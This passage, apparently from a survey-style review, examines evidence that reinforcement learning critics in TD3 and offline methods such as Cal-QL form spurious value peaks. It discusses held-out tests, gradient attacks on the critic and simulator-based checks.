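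*POISE* repeated the comparison with spectral normalization on only the layer before the output layer, and this caused no collapse. Returns stayed between 96% and 112% of ordinary TD3's on the four tasks with positive returns, and jitter fell by up to 36%. The collapse therefore came from how Lee, Kwak and colleagues applied spectral normalization, not from the method itself, which agrees with what Gogianu and colleagues found when they normalized too many layers.

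The gradient penalty also looked better on Lunar Lander in the later paper. With the same weight of 0.01, jitter was 1.29 against 1.58 for ordinary TD3, and the return was 258 against 214. Chance could easily explain the difference between the papers, since ordinary TD3's jitter had a standard deviation of 1.31 across runs in the earlier one. On Ant, however, the same weight cut the return from 4,856 to 1,512. In both papers, PAVE reduces jitter more than either general method, but the results don't establish that general smoothing makes jitter worse.

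### Testing the critic at actions it has not seen

Curvature statistics describe only the critic, so they can't distinguish false peaks from real ones. A few studies have also tested the critic's values at actions outside its training data.

In *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) tested a critic's accuracy outside its training data while training a TD3 agent to make a simulated dog walk. They held 5% of transitions out of training. At regular intervals they measured the critic's error on these transitions, then reset the simulator to the same states, took the action that the current actor would choose, and measured the error again. The critic was less accurate on held-out transitions than on its training data, and less accurate still at the actor's own actions, even with the minimum of two critics and a network designed to prevent runaway values.

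The gap at the actor's actions is consistent with the actor being drawn to overrated actions, but it could also arise simply because those actions differ from the recorded ones. The error compares the critic's estimate with one real reward plus the critic's own estimate at the next state, so a critic that is equally wrong at both states would look accurate. In a separate comparison of values with returns, overestimation grew as the agent trained more often on each new transition, and early overestimates faded slowly.

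Voelcker and colleagues then replaced 5% of each training batch with transitions from a learned model of the environment, using the current actor's actions. This closed the gap between the actor's actions and the held-out ones, and the early overestimation disappeared. Model transitions with random actions gave no such benefit, and those agents performed about as badly as agents without model data. The critic evidently needed corrections near the actor's choices. The result doesn't show how wide the errors were, because in a body with many joints a random action is almost always too far from the actor's to correct either a narrow error or a broad one.

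They also used a gradient attack, of the kind used to fool image classifiers, to look for steep places in the critic near the actor's action on three humanoid tasks. Small changes to the action changed the critic's value more when it was trained without model data. This was true throughout training on the running task and in the middle of training on standing and walking. Steeper values are not necessarily wrong, and this test did not include a comparison with real returns.

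The clearest evidence of false maxima comes from offline training. *Policy Agnostic RL* (2024) trained critics on recordings of a robot arm in a simulated kitchen with Cal-QL, a variant of CQL that limits how far it lowers values. Whenever the algorithm needed an action, it used the cross-entropy method to search for the one with the highest critic value, starting from random actions. The experimenters then had the robot take these actions and compared the critic's values with the returns.

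At the end of offline training, the critic's values were far above the returns. They were even higher than the values it gave much later, after online practice had made the policy far better. On another kitchen dataset, the experimenters removed a built-in limit on the critic's output, and its values became large positive numbers. These values must be wrong, because no reward in this task is positive.

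The resulting policies scored at or near zero after offline training. The paper's own method, which samples actions from an imitation policy and improves them with a few small gradient steps, did much better. The wide search had therefore found actions that the critic overrated and that were worse than available alternatives, which is close to the definition of a spurious peak. However, the two methods' critics differed because each trained on targets computed with its own kind of search, so bootstrapping may have inflated the values that the wide search later found. Nobody plotted the critic's values around the chosen actions either, so those actions could lie on narrow peaks or on broad plateaus far from the data.

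Pessimistic penalties can also make critics steeper. *RankQ* (2026) tracked the largest component of the action gradient and its spread during offline and online training on a cube-stacking task. CQL produced the largest spikes and Cal-QL smaller ones, and the spikes shrank later in offline training. Pushing values down next to recorded actions naturally creates steep slopes. These slopes may point back toward the data, as intended, so a gradient spike is poor evidence of a spurious peak.

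### Why there is still no rate

Other studies that examine critics directly use plots or small tests. *Zeroth-Order Supervised Policy Improvement* (2020) plotted TD3's critic on Pendulum, where a motor must swing a hanging rod upright. In many states, the actor's action was not the one with the highest critic value. Some of the critic's extra maxima may be real, since a rod at rest can swing up equally well in either direction.

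An appendix to *Greedy Actor-Critic* (2018) describes a test of whether the critic's slope can be trusted, which takes little computation. At evaluation time, the program took up to ten further steps up the critic from its chosen action. If the critic rises toward a false peak, these extra steps should lower the real return. They made no difference on Pendulum and seemed to help on Swimmer. This is mild evidence against harmful peaks close to the chosen actions, though ten steps may not have reached very far.

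*Much Ado About Noising* (2025) estimates true action values, which a critic's values could be checked against. It does this by running repeated simulated episodes for many actions that an imitation policy might take in one critical state of a robot task. The aim was to find out whether good actions fall into separate groups, so the paper doesn't compare its estimates with a critic's. The estimates also cover only actions the imitation policy would produce, and false peaks may lie elsewhere.

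None of these studies reports the share of states in which a critic has a spurious peak, or counts local maxima and checks them against true values. The simulator would allow such a check. PAVE and POISE used MuJoCo for their walking robots, and *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) describes how to return it to a recorded state by setting the joint positions and velocities. The motion is deterministic unless the experimenter adds noise, so one run per action is enough for a deterministic actor. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards more than 500 steps away keep less than 1% of their weight. Checking 121 actions in each of 100 Hopper states with 500-step runs would take about 6 million simulated steps, six times as many as training the agent, but with no network updates.
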